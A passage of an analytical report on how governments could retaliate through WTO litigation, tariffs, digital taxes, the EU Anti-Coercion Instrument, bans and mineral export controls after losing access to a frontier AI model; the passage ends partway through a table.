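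Washington's practical argument is that such litigation is "futile", because no government will withdraw a measure that it considers essential to its security. The steel cases support this, since the United States kept its tariffs after losing. But a ruling can still be a correct reading of the treaty if a government ignores it, and the panels' reading leaves governments a good deal of freedom to choose their own security interests and decide what is necessary to protect them. Russia, for example, won with an explanation that the panel called allusive.

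The history of the security exception does not clearly support either side. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article, argues that past practice does not make the clause entirely self-judging. It discusses a 1949 case in which Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls and the other members voted to reject the complaint. This is the closest precedent to a model cut-off, but governments decided it by vote early in the Cold War, and it settled little about what the clause means. The panel in the Russian case surveyed the whole record and found no common understanding among members.

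The proposed interpretation would need the support of three-quarters of the members. If they adopted it, Canada's case would end as soon as the United States invoked the security exception. The conference at Yaoundé produced no meaningful outcome on reform, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), a running record that two trade specialists keep.

In December 2024 the Biden administration proposed that a country hurt by a security measure should bring a "non-violation" complaint. In such a complaint, the country argues that a measure, even a legal one, has taken away a benefit it could reasonably expect. The remedy is a rebalancing of trade between the two countries, and the other government does not have to withdraw the measure. The security section of the March 2026 paper leaves this proposal out, and International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations'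 Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still agrees with it. The proposal would do little for Canada anyway, because a non-violation claim under GATS has to rest on a specific promise to open a market, and the United States never promised to supply anyone with American AI.

In the March paper, the United States also criticises the equal-treatment rule as "largely honored in the breach" and wants members to consider making it conditional, for example on how open a country's market is. It quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, who criticised the rule in January when writing about closed markets and subsidies. Five months later, however, the European Commission relied on non-discrimination when it objected to the Anthropic order. The EU will find that argument harder to make if it helps to loosen the rule.

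### Applying the tests to a model cut-off

In a dispute with Canada, the United States would first struggle to show an emergency, since nothing in relations between the two countries comes close to one. But Article XXI does not require the emergency to involve the complaining country, so Washington could point to its relations with Russia or China, whose military intelligence services Lutnick cited in June. This could satisfy the Russian panel's definition as long as the war in Ukraine or a similar conflict lasts, but the Hong Kong panel's definition would be harder to meet. Officials also said in June that the government needed time to harden its own computer systems. That is a real security interest, but a software weakness is not an emergency in international relations.

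Washington would also have to show that shutting out Canadians is a plausible way to stop Russian spies. It could argue that a ban on Russia alone would be easy to evade, because a Russian agent can open an account anywhere. Canada would reply that an agent can also use an American's account, and that the order hurts bystanders, as the Saudi refusal to prosecute broadcast pirates did. The test is lenient, so a panel might well accept the American explanation. Canada would have a better chance of winning on whether there is an emergency in international relations.

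If the United States cut off only China, it would have a plausible security reason for keeping a model that finds software flaws away from a military rival. The harder part would be showing a near-breakdown in relations. The Hong Kong panel did not find one between the United States and China in 2022, so Washington would need to show that relations had since become much worse, perhaps through a crisis over Taiwan.

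The United States might have a stronger case under the clause on military supply, which no panel has yet applied to a security measure. The panel in the Russia case said that "relating to" requires a close and genuine link between a measure and its aim. A ban on customers who work for the Chinese army would easily meet that standard, but a ban on all Chinese nationals, including a student in Ohio, would meet it only if the United States could show that ordinary use of the model indirectly serves the army.

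The same law would apply to China's drafted limits on exports of its own models. In the Russian case China argued that panels may review a security claim but must do so with extreme caution, and that members have "sole discretion" over their own security interests. That position leaves China room to defend its own export limits. Limits on moving weights abroad would come closer to falling under the goods rules than limits on hosted access.

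### China's complaint about chip controls

The closest real case, DS615, concerns chips, and China has taken only the first step in it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On 12 December China asked for WTO consultations, the talks that must come before a panel (Kanth, 2022, *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*). The Chinese commerce ministry called the complaint a "necessary way" to defend China's legitimate interests, according to the Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*.

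When Taiwan asked to join the talks, citing its 26 per cent share of global semiconductor revenue, USTR reserved the American position on national security issues in its reply. China does not appear to have asked for a panel since. It would have a strong claim under Article XI, because chips are goods and the United States restricts their export openly. But the United States could keep any ruling from taking effect by appealing it. A ruling that narrowed the security exception would also bind China, which has its own export controls to defend.

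Members can also complain without suing, by raising a "trade concern" in a WTO council. At the services council's meetings from 30 November to 4 December 2026, members discussed American semiconductor measures, among others. Access to AI models is not among the topics in the WTO's *Services bodies discuss digital payments, LDC participation and trade trends* (2026). Members raised 241 concerns in the goods council between 1995 and May 2026 but have reported only 85 of them as fully or partly resolved, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026).

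### Why appeals lead nowhere

A panel's report takes legal effect when the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, adopts it. Adoption is almost automatic because, under the "negative consensus" rule, members adopt a report unless all of them, including the winner, agree not to. The one way to prevent this is for a party to appeal first, as the United States mentioned in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). The report then has to wait for the Appellate Body.

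All seven seats on the Appellate Body are empty because the United States has blocked every appointment for years, under presidents of both parties. The European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) notes that the WTO has not been able to guarantee a binding appeal since 11 December 2019. A losing government can therefore file an appeal that nobody will hear, which trade lawyers call appealing into the void. The United States did this with the steel and Hong Kong rulings. Trade Law Daily (2024) described the Hong Kong case as "in limbo", and China said that a restored appeals body would be the right place to complain about a panel's mistakes.

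On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacant seats on its Appellate Body. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports the American reply that the Appellate Body had invented rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and that the United States had already identified 56 examples. The United States still uses the system when it suits. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that at a meeting in February the United States blocked the same proposal and also appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits to the Appellate Body.

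Some members have agreed to settle their appeals by arbitration instead, through the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Canada, China, the EU and Japan belong to it, but the United States does not. So Canada could get a final ruling on Chinese limits on model exports but not on American ones. In October 2026 members discussed making panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void. Trade β Blog reports no movement on any part of dispute settlement reform since December 2024.

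Even a working appeals court would be too slow for an order like June's Anthropic order, which lasted 18 days. Countries normally have to spend 60 days in consultations before they can ask for a panel. Brazil's complaint about new American tariffs shows the usual pace. The two countries held talks on 25 September 2026 without success, and Brazil asked for a panel on 24 November. The United States objected, which a member can do once, so Brazil has to ask again. WTO rulings also generally require a government to change a measure, but not to pay for harm done before the ruling. A government that cuts off a model for a few months and then restores access would therefore generally face no WTO penalty.

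### Retaliation with and without permission

WTO law permits retaliation, but only near the end of this procedure. After members adopt a ruling, the loser gets a reasonable time to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If it fails to comply and they cannot agree on compensation, the winner can ask the Dispute Settlement Body for permission to suspend concessions, for example by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Members grant this by negative consensus too. The retaliation may not exceed the harm, and arbitrators decide the amount if the loser disputes it. Indonesia made such a request against the EU in 2026, in a case about palm-oil biofuels. The EU objected that it had already changed its rules in April.

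An appeal into the void prevents this procedure from starting, because without an adopted ruling there is nothing to comply with. Governments that retaliate anyway do so without permission. A panel ruled on such retaliation in DS558, a complaint the United States brought after China responded to the American steel and aluminium tariffs with extra duties on American products in April 2018.

China argued that the American tariffs were really safeguards, the temporary tariffs that a country may impose when a surge of imports injures an industry. If an exporting country gets no compensation for a safeguard, it can withdraw equivalent concessions. China listed the features that make a measure a safeguard and said that courts should look at what a measure does, whatever a government calls it. The WTO panel report *China* (2023) also gives the American answer that the United States had never invoked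 the safeguards rules. The United States said it had acted under Article XXI, and that the safeguards agreement does not cover measures that a member takes under other GATT provisions.

In August 2023 the panel sided with the United States, finding that China had no right to rebalance and that its duties broke WTO rules. *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this the first American win in the steel disputes. The panel accepted that the US tariffs were security measures, which defeated China's case for retaliating, although four earlier panels had held that the security exception did not excuse those tariffs. China then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases, as the United States had done before it. Panels had found both sets of duties illegal, but with the appeals pending neither government had to remove its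 own.

A country that loses access to a model would be in a weaker position than China was. It could not call the cut-off a safeguard, since safeguards limit imports. WTO rules also bar it from retaliating based on its own judgment that the other side has broken the law.

A country that retaliates might invoke the security exception itself. A WTO panel allowed, under Article XXI, Russian transit bans meant to stop traders from evading food import bans that Russia had imposed in response to foreign sanctions. But that was during an armed conflict, and few governments would want to claim that losing access to an AI model had put them in a comparable situation.

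Since 2021, EU law has allowed the European Commission to retaliate against services as well as goods when the EU wins a panel ruling and the losing country appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. But the EU must first win before a panel, and Ukraine's case against Russia took more than two years to reach a panel ruling.

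## Closing the home market: tariffs, taxes and bans

A government can penalise the restricting country's exporters without waiting for a WTO ruling, because it controls who may sell in its own market and on what terms. It can raise tariffs on their goods, tax their digital revenue or ban purchases from them. Raising tariffs without authorisation normally breaks WTO rules, as China's response to the American steel tariffs did, but the other country must then go through the same slow WTO procedure to challenge it. Because the AI company has already stopped selling the model, most of the cost falls on companies that had no part in the cut-off.

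### Why a tariff cannot reach the model

Tariffs are hard to apply to AI services. Customs officers charge a duty based on a product's type, value and origin, and collect it when the product crosses the border. Suppose an architect in Lyon pays 20 euros a month for an American chatbot that runs in a data centre in Ireland. No officer sees her prompts, and there is no clear moment of import. Her fee covers however many answers she asks for, so no single answer has a price. The service could count as American because of its developer or Irish because of its computers. In *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, a study for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, Jose (2026) lists these obstacles for digital products in general and expects them to hold governments back for some years.

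Until this year, WTO members had also promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They made this promise, known as the e-commerce moratorium, in 1998 and kept renewing it for 28 years, but they never defined an electronic transmission. Indonesia took the term to mean only the signal that carries a film or a program, which would leave governments free to tax the value of the film. Australia, Japan, the EU and others thought the promise covered the content too. Jose describes the moratorium as soft law, which no member could have enforced through a WTO dispute. Indonesia was the only member to create a tariff line for software and other digital goods sent electronically, and it set the rate at zero.

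The moratorium lapsed at the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé. The United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted the usual two years. The chair said ministers "ran out of time", according to Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). Türkiye announced in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension. But the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, took no decision in October, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports.

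Smaller groups of WTO members have meanwhile promised each other not to charge duties on electronic transmissions. In March, 67 members agreed on a way to start applying an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which permanently rules out duties on transmissions and their content. Another group, which had 23 members in May, has promised the same since 8 May. At the October meeting, the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting the deposit of the e-commerce agreement, and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

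A country outside both groups can now put a duty on American AI subscriptions without breaking a promise not to charge duties on electronic transmissions. The duty would raise no money from the best American model, which has been withdrawn, and would only make the remaining ones more expensive for the country's own users.

### What a tariff on other goods would have to cover

So the government has to tax something else, such as whiskey or machinery. How much it has to tax depends on how strongly buyers react to the price.

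Suppose that a cut-off costs a country's users 500 million euros a year, and that the government wants American exporters to lose the same amount in sales. It chooses a tariff of 25 per cent. Assume that the exporters keep their prices, so that buyers pay the whole tariff, and that import demand falls by 2 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in price. Prices go up by 25 per cent and imports fall by about 50 per cent. The government must therefore tax goods worth about 1 billion euros a year, of which half will then stop coming:

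500 million ÷ (0.25 × 2) = 1 billion euros

The amount of goods the government has to tax depends on how demand responds to price. If demand falls by only 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price, the government has to tax 2 billion euros of goods. The straight-line rule also exaggerates the effect of a large tariff. If each further 1 per cent rise in price cuts the remaining demand by the same percentage, a 25 per cent tariff cuts imports by 36 per cent, and the government has to tax about 1.4 billion euros of goods. The EU could easily find enough goods to tax, since it imported about 335 billion euros' worth from the United States in 2024.

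European buyers would also bear some of the cost. Under the first set of assumptions, they would still import 500 million euros of American goods and pay 125 million in tariffs, which would go to public budgets in Europe. Buyers who switch to more expensive or worse alternatives would lose roughly another 60 million, with no matching gain to anyone else.

A bigger weakness of the calculation is that it treats lost sales as lost profits. A Kentucky distiller that loses a European order saves the cost of making the whiskey, and may sell some of it elsewhere. If exporters earn 10 cents on each euro of sales, losing 500 million euros in sales costs them about 50 million in profit. To cut their profits by 500 million, the government would have to tax about 10 billion euros of goods, and its own buyers would pay ten times as much as in the first calculation.

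Governments partly make up for this by targeting goods from politically important places. In 2018 the EU answered the American steel tariffs with 25 per cent duties on whiskey, motorcycles and jeans, among other products. The United States still kept its tariffs on European steel for more than three years, then replaced them with quotas. A distiller can complain to its senator about a trade war over steel, but it would have a harder time arguing that the government should release a hacking-capable AI model to foreigners to help whiskey exports.

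### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax avoids the customs problem because the government charges it on a company's revenue from local users rather than at the border. France has taxed large digital companies at 3 per cent of such revenue since 2019, and Britain has charged 2 per cent since 2020. Both set revenue thresholds so high that most companies that pay are American. These taxes cover activities like online advertising, marketplaces and social media, so a government would probably have to amend its law to include subscriptions to AI models.

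The rates are low for this purpose. To collect 500 million euros at 3 per cent, a government needs about 16.7 billion euros of taxable revenue. Companies can also pass the tax on to customers. Google added a 2 per cent surcharge to advertisements shown in Britain, so British advertisers paid much of the tax.

The main American tool against these taxes is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets Washington investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs. In 2020 it announced 25 per cent tariffs on 1.3 billion dollars of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags, over the French digital tax, but suspended them before they took effect. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its planned tax, and Ottawa dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. American pressure doesn't always work, since Britain kept its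 tax when it made a trade deal with Washington that spring.

The United States also uses Section 301 on other subjects. In June 2026 it opened an investigation into how Germany prices medicines, which *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) cites as an example of the law's unpredictability. In July it put an additional 12.5 per cent tariff on Chinese goods under the same law, according to *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (China Daily, 2026).

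In August 2025 Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on exports of American technology and chips against any country with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory. In December his trade office named European companies, including the French AI company Mistral, that might face fees or restrictions if the EU kept up such policies. A government that answers a model cut-off with a digital tax therefore also risks losing access to American chips, which it would need to build a replacement model.

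### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, is a law for responding to economic pressure from abroad. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument* traces it to a dispute over Taiwan. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office with "Taiwanese" in its name, although other countries usually allow only "Taipei". China restricted trade in Lithuanian goods and pressed other European firms not to use Lithuanian components. Because China acted informally, the EU found it hard to respond through the WTO or its existing trade laws.

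The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) sets out the procedure for responding to coercion. The European Commission first examines the foreign measure, on its own initiative or after a request, and should normally finish within four months. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the member governments sit, to confirm this by a qualified majority. That requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Council has eight weeks to act and can take longer, but normally no more than ten weeks in total. The Commission then calls on the other country to stop and offers talks.

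If the talks fail, the Commission can adopt countermeasures, provided they are necessary and in the EU's interest. It should normally assess this within six months. A committee of member states votes on the draft, and the Commission can't go ahead at that stage if the committee fails to reach an opinion. The measures normally start within three months of adoption, which gives the other country a last chance to back down.

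The EU would need about fifteen months if every step took its full normal time. It can move faster, because these times are mostly upper limits and it can skip the final warning in urgent cases. But the June order against Anthropic ended after eighteen days, when a Commission examination would hardly have begun.

The regulation lists ten kinds of countermeasure. The EU may raise tariffs, restrict imports or exports, limit goods in transit and shut foreign bidders out of public contracts. It may also restrict services, foreign investment, banking and insurance, and the protection of foreigners' intellectual property, or keep chemicals and food products off its market. Some of these measures could reach American technology companies directly. Many of these companies sell to Europeans through subsidiaries in the EU, and the regulation allows measures against those subsidiaries if the countermeasures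 would otherwise be too easy to avoid.

The EU also buys more from the United States in services than in goods, so it has more services purchases to withhold. In 2024 it bought about 148 billion euros more in services from the United States than it sold there. But the countermeasures must not exceed the injury to the EU. That injury was small in June, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and open models only months behind were still available and could do most of the same work.

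#### Is a cut-off coercion?

Under the regulation, a country engages in coercion when it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state do something, stop doing something or change a decision. The Commission considers the size of the damage when judging how serious a case is, but damage alone does not meet the definition.

The June order almost certainly fails this test, because Washington asked nothing of Europe. The law professor Théodore Christakis makes a closely related argument in *The Anthropic episode*, though he does not discuss the instrument. He notes that officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. In his view, the order singled out foreigners because export control was the strongest legal tool available and works by nationality. He had criticised this distinction because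 it kept French and British cyber defenders away from the models and did nothing about American criminals.

The other country's claim of national security would not be decisive. The Commission and the Council weigh five factors, one of which is whether the country acts on a "legitimate concern that is internationally recognised", such as international peace and security. Keeping a hacking tool from Russian military intelligence would probably qualify, but making allies wait until American agencies had protected their own systems, which an official also gave as a reason in June, is a weaker case. Another factor is whether the country seriously tried to settle the matter beforehand, and Christakis notes that Washington did not consult or even warn its allies.

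The order would meet the definition, whatever its original purpose, if the United States offered the EU one of the "trusted partner" exemptions discussed at the G7 summit in return for repealing a digital tax or dropping a case against an American platform. Trump's threat of August 2025 is an even closer match, because he named the policies he wanted removed and the regulation covers credible threats as well as actions. A more careful government would leave its demand unstated, as China largely did with Lithuania. The Commission would then have to infer the demand, for example from evidence that only countries that changed their policies regained access to the model.

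#### Why the EU has not used it

EU governments have considered using the instrument at least twice, both times in response to American pressure. According to the German Marshall Fund, the EU almost activated it after the tariffs of April 2025, before the two sides made a deal that summer. In January 2026, Trump threatened an additional 10 per cent tariff on goods from eight European countries over his demands for Greenland. Hajdari (2026) reported that some governments were considering the instrument again, and EU leaders reportedly asked the Commission to speed up its preparations. Trump later withdrew the threat.

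The June order did not lead to such measures. The EU only protested and negotiated with the White House, although its own cybersecurity agency was among the users cut off (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026).

Zurstrassen and Schaupp think the real constraint on the instrument is political. They argue that the EU already has what it needs to respond to coercion, if member states will agree to use it. They accept that some of the new trade tools EU leaders requested from the Commission in October 2026 would be useful against dependence on a single supplier or foreign overcapacity.

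*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, Schaupp's November 2026 paper for the Global Trade Policy Observatory, uses a dataset of 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. The countries that were targeted or especially exposed never made up a qualified majority. The broadest episode involved seven countries, fewer than the 15 needed, and 12 member states do not appear in the data. So most of the governments that have to confirm an episode of coercion have not suffered from it and fear being next. Schaupp proposes letting the Commission confirm coercion on its own, while governments keep control over the countermeasures.

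One reason for doing so is that a finding by itself imposes no economic cost on the other country. But the German Marshall Fund thinks that merely opening an investigation would be a major political signal, and a government like Trump's might respond without waiting for the countermeasures.

Unlike the 27 episodes, a model cut-off would probably hit all member states at once, which would make it easier to reach the majority that has been missing. But every member state also depends on American cloud services and would be exposed to any further US action, so they might all be reluctant to respond.

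### Bans on chips

A ban's effect does not depend on how buyers respond to higher prices, because the government orders them to stop buying. China has the most experience using bans to respond to technology controls, although it usually cites security rather than retaliation as the reason.

Its first prominent target was Micron, an American maker of memory chips. In May 2023, seven months after the United States restricted advanced chip exports to China, the Chinese internet regulator announced that Micron's products had failed a security review. The regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them but published no technical evidence. Micron told investors that about half of its revenue from customers headquartered in China was at risk, or a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue.

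Micron was a good target for China's ban because Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea made equivalent chips, and a global oversupply in 2023 let Chinese buyers switch cheaply. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because those sales had never recovered from the ban. But demand for AI memory elsewhere raised the company's total annual revenue from 15.5 billion dollars in 2023 to 37.4 billion in 2025. Washington did not soften its controls in response to the ban, and tightened them in October 2023.

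China's limits on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, are harder to judge because the United States restricted the same trade. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip designed for China to comply with earlier controls, but it relented in July. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors", which the company denied, and discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. In September they told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported that by November new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips, and those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign ones.

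Nvidia sold 17 billion dollars' worth of products in China in its financial year to January 2025, 13 per cent of its total. In the quarter to October 2025 it sold about 50 million dollars of H20s. American controls started that collapse, so China's ban can explain only why sales did not recover. Nvidia's total revenue in that quarter was 57 billion dollars, up 62 per cent from a year earlier.

Washington then loosened its rules, which it had not done in Micron's case. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for months that the controls were handing the Chinese market to local rivals, and China's refusal of the weaker chip made his argument more plausible. AI Frontiers attributes the permission to China's importance as a market. If so,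 the ban helped China by making an American exporter lobby on its behalf, but Nvidia would have lobbied anyway.

The limits also had drawbacks for China. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, one of China's best AI developers, had delayed a new model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which officials had encouraged it to use. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. Samsung's memory chips can replace Micron's, but in 2025 China had no equally good replacement for Nvidia's training chips.

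### Bans on AI services

The closest thing to a ban on an American frontier model in response to an access restriction came from a company, Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models. It banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026. A developer had found code in the tool that detected whether a user was in China or connected to a Chinese AI laboratory. *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (The News International, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had added the code in March to prevent distillation and would remove it.

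The ban did little harm to Anthropic, which did not serve China, but it took away a tool that Alibaba's staff were apparently using despite Anthropic's rules. The ban makes more sense as protection than as punishment, because Alibaba had just learned that a foreign tool was checking who its users were and had good reason to wonder what else the tool collected.

Most government bans on foreign AI services have started from worries about data. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices a few days later. Neither country had lost access to a Chinese model. In October 2026 the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and an abuse of the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *China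 firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry promised "all necessary measures" but announced none, and asked Washington to use the two countries' AI dialogue.

The direct loss to Chinese companies is probably small. American federal agencies were unlikely to be large customers, and many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers earn nothing from downloads. Because the weights are open, a wider ban would be hard to enforce and would mostly hurt Americans. The News International reports that some American companies have chosen Chinese models to save money. In July, nearly 200 American start-ups urged their government not to cut off Chinese open models, though that figure comes from China's commerce ministry, as reported by China Daily. The October order applies to government offices and does not cover those companies.

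### When a ban hurts the country that imposes it

A ban costs the country that imposes it the difference between what its firms gain from the banned product and what they would gain from the next best one. Suppose a country's firms pay 100 million euros a year for an American model that is worth 300 million to them, so they gain 200 million. If they can switch to a rival that is worth 250 million and costs 80 million, their gain falls to 170 million, so the ban costs them 30 million and costs the American company 100 million in sales. If the best rival is worth only 120 million at the same price, their gain falls to 40 million and the ban costs them 160 million, which is more than the seller loses in revenue and far more than it loses in profit.

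Micron's chips were easier to replace than Nvidia's training chips. How easily a frontier model can be replaced depends on the task. AI Frontiers argues that most European businesses could do without the very best model, and that many buyers choose cheaper Chinese ones for ordinary work. The main exception is finding software flaws before attackers do. After the June order, the Finnish MEP Aura Salla argued that "Europe is better off without these models" because of their cyber risks and weak safeguards. Christakis calls this position counterproductive for cyber defence, because European banks and hospitals would have to protect themselves with worse tools while attackers still used whatever they could get.

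A ban in response to a cut-off is especially hard on the country that imposes it, because that country has already lost the best model. If Europe had banned American AI in June, it would also have given up GPT-5.5 and the older Claude models, which kept its losses small, and it would have punished OpenAI for an order against Anthropic. Threatening a ban might be more useful than imposing one, since American AI companies want European customers and data centres. Anthropic needs more computing capacity so badly that in May 2026 it agreed to pay 1.25 billion dollars a month to rent some from a competitor, xAI.

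A government could limit the ban to its own offices, as Washington did in October, and let private firms buy what they like. Europe could do this with fairly little disruption because, as AI Frontiers notes, American models, unlike American cloud services, are not yet deeply embedded in European public administration. But this also means American AI companies earn little there and would have little reason to press Washington for a change.

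## Withholding inputs: retaliatory export controls

A retaliatory export control limits what the restricting country can buy, whereas tariffs and bans limit what it can sell. The excluded government requires its exporters to get a licence before shipping something the other country's factories need, such as a metal, chemical or component. Officials can then refuse or delay the licences. China has done this repeatedly since the United States restricted its access to advanced chips in October 2022. That conflict is the closest guide to what a country might withhold after losing access to a frontier model, although few countries have as much to withhold as China.

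### Why a cheap input can stop a factory

A carmaker that runs out of a ten-cent transistor cannot finish a 30,000-dollar car. The country withholding the transistor loses ten cents of sales, while the carmaker loses its profit on the car. If the country retaliated with a tariff instead, its own buyers would pay much of the cost.

How soon the factory stops depends on its stock and on what it can buy elsewhere:

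months of cover = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly supply from elsewhere)

Suppose that a country's factories use 10 tonnes of a metal a month, hold 24 tonnes in stock and can get 2 tonnes a month from other suppliers. They draw 8 tonnes a month from stock, so the stock lasts three months. If a new refinery takes two years to build, they face 21 months of shortage.

An export control hurts most when one country supplies nearly all of a product, buyers hold little stock and replacements take years. Gallium, a metal used in radar and fast chargers, meets all three conditions. China produces about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium. Refiners extract it as a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, so producers can't add supply by opening gallium mines.

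The same formula shows how a control weakens. If the factories find another 4 tonnes a month elsewhere, their stock lasts six months instead of three. If they also redesign their products to cut their use to 8 tonnes a month, it lasts a year. High prices encourage both changes and attract traders who route the metal through third countries. Buyers who have been through one shortage usually hold more stock and pay extra for a safer source.

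### Gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony

China responded to the October 2022 US chip controls with a WTO complaint (DS615), and its companies looked for ways around the rules. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes two of the weaknesses they found. Developers could train AI models on large numbers of weaker chips, and sellers could stay under the limit on how fast chips exchange data. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, released on 17 October 2023, closed many of these gaps.

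By then China had started to control minerals. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government announced limits on exports of chipmaking machines, China's commerce ministry said exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August. China exported about 5 tonnes of gallium and 8 tonnes of germanium in July, and none of either in August. Exports resumed in the autumn as officials approved licences. Three days after the October 2023 update, the ministry announced similar licensing rules for some kinds of graphite, the main material in battery anodes. Rules for antimony, which manufacturers use in ammunition and flame retardants, followed in September 2024.

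The ministry cited national security each time and did not call these licences retaliation, so the evidence that they were is mostly their timing. China's next step was more clearly retaliatory. On 2 December 2024 the United States extended its chip controls again, and a day later China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and of any dual-use item (one with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) called this a quick response and expected China to hold something back for the incoming Trump administration.

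The US Geological Survey had estimated a month earlier that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American GDP by 3.4 billion dollars. American companies import only a few million dollars' worth of gallium metal a year, so the damage could be far out of proportion to the value of the trade. The visible effect was on prices. The price of antimony trioxide in Rotterdam had already more than tripled during 2024, to about 39,000 dollars a tonne just before the ban.

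Traders soon found a way round the ban. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, which suggests that at least some of it came from China. Washington did not relax its chip rules in response to the ban, and in January 2025 it issued the far broader AI Diffusion Rule.

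### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

Rare earths gave China a stronger position. These metals are used in the powerful magnets in car motors, wind turbines and missiles, and China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China required export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. So China was responding to tariffs rather than to a chip rule, but the control soon affected chips too.

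Factories ran short of rare-earth magnets within weeks. Chinese exports of the magnets fell to about 1,240 tonnes in May, roughly three-quarters less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. In Europe the price of dysprosium tripled in about a month to 850 dollars a kilogram, and terbium rose from 965 to 3,000 dollars. The licence requirement applied to every destination, so it also hurt Japanese and European companies, whose governments had not imposed the tariffs.

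The United States retaliated in late May by restricting sales of chip design software and jet engine parts to China. The two governments agreed a truce in London in June, and Washington lifted those restrictions in early July. Later that month it let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the deal on magnets. This is the best evidence that withholding a mineral can get a restriction on AI technology loosened. But Nvidia had been lobbying for the decision, and Lutnick also argued that selling China a second-rate chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

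The conflict escalated again in the autumn. On 29 September BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by them, which brought in thousands of subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced licensing requirements for five more rare earths, along with controls on some battery materials, industrial diamonds and processing equipment. Foreign manufacturers would also need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the products' value. The usual threshold under American rules is 25 per cent. Chinese officials would decide case by case on rare earths for the most advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses.

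Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. He and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, reached an agreement in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year, before most of them had taken effect, and soon afterwards it also suspended the 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. In return, the United States suspended its month-old ownership rule for a year and cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20 to 10 per cent. The United States still limited sales of its best chips under its controls of 2022 to 2024, and China still required licences for the seven rare earths.

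When the one-year suspension expired, China renewed it for only two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the renewal was part of a wider pause in trade countermeasures while the two governments negotiated a longer deal. The table shows the status of the mineral measures in early December 2026.

| Chinese measure | Start | Position in early December 2026 |
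|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, all destinations | August 2023 | In force |
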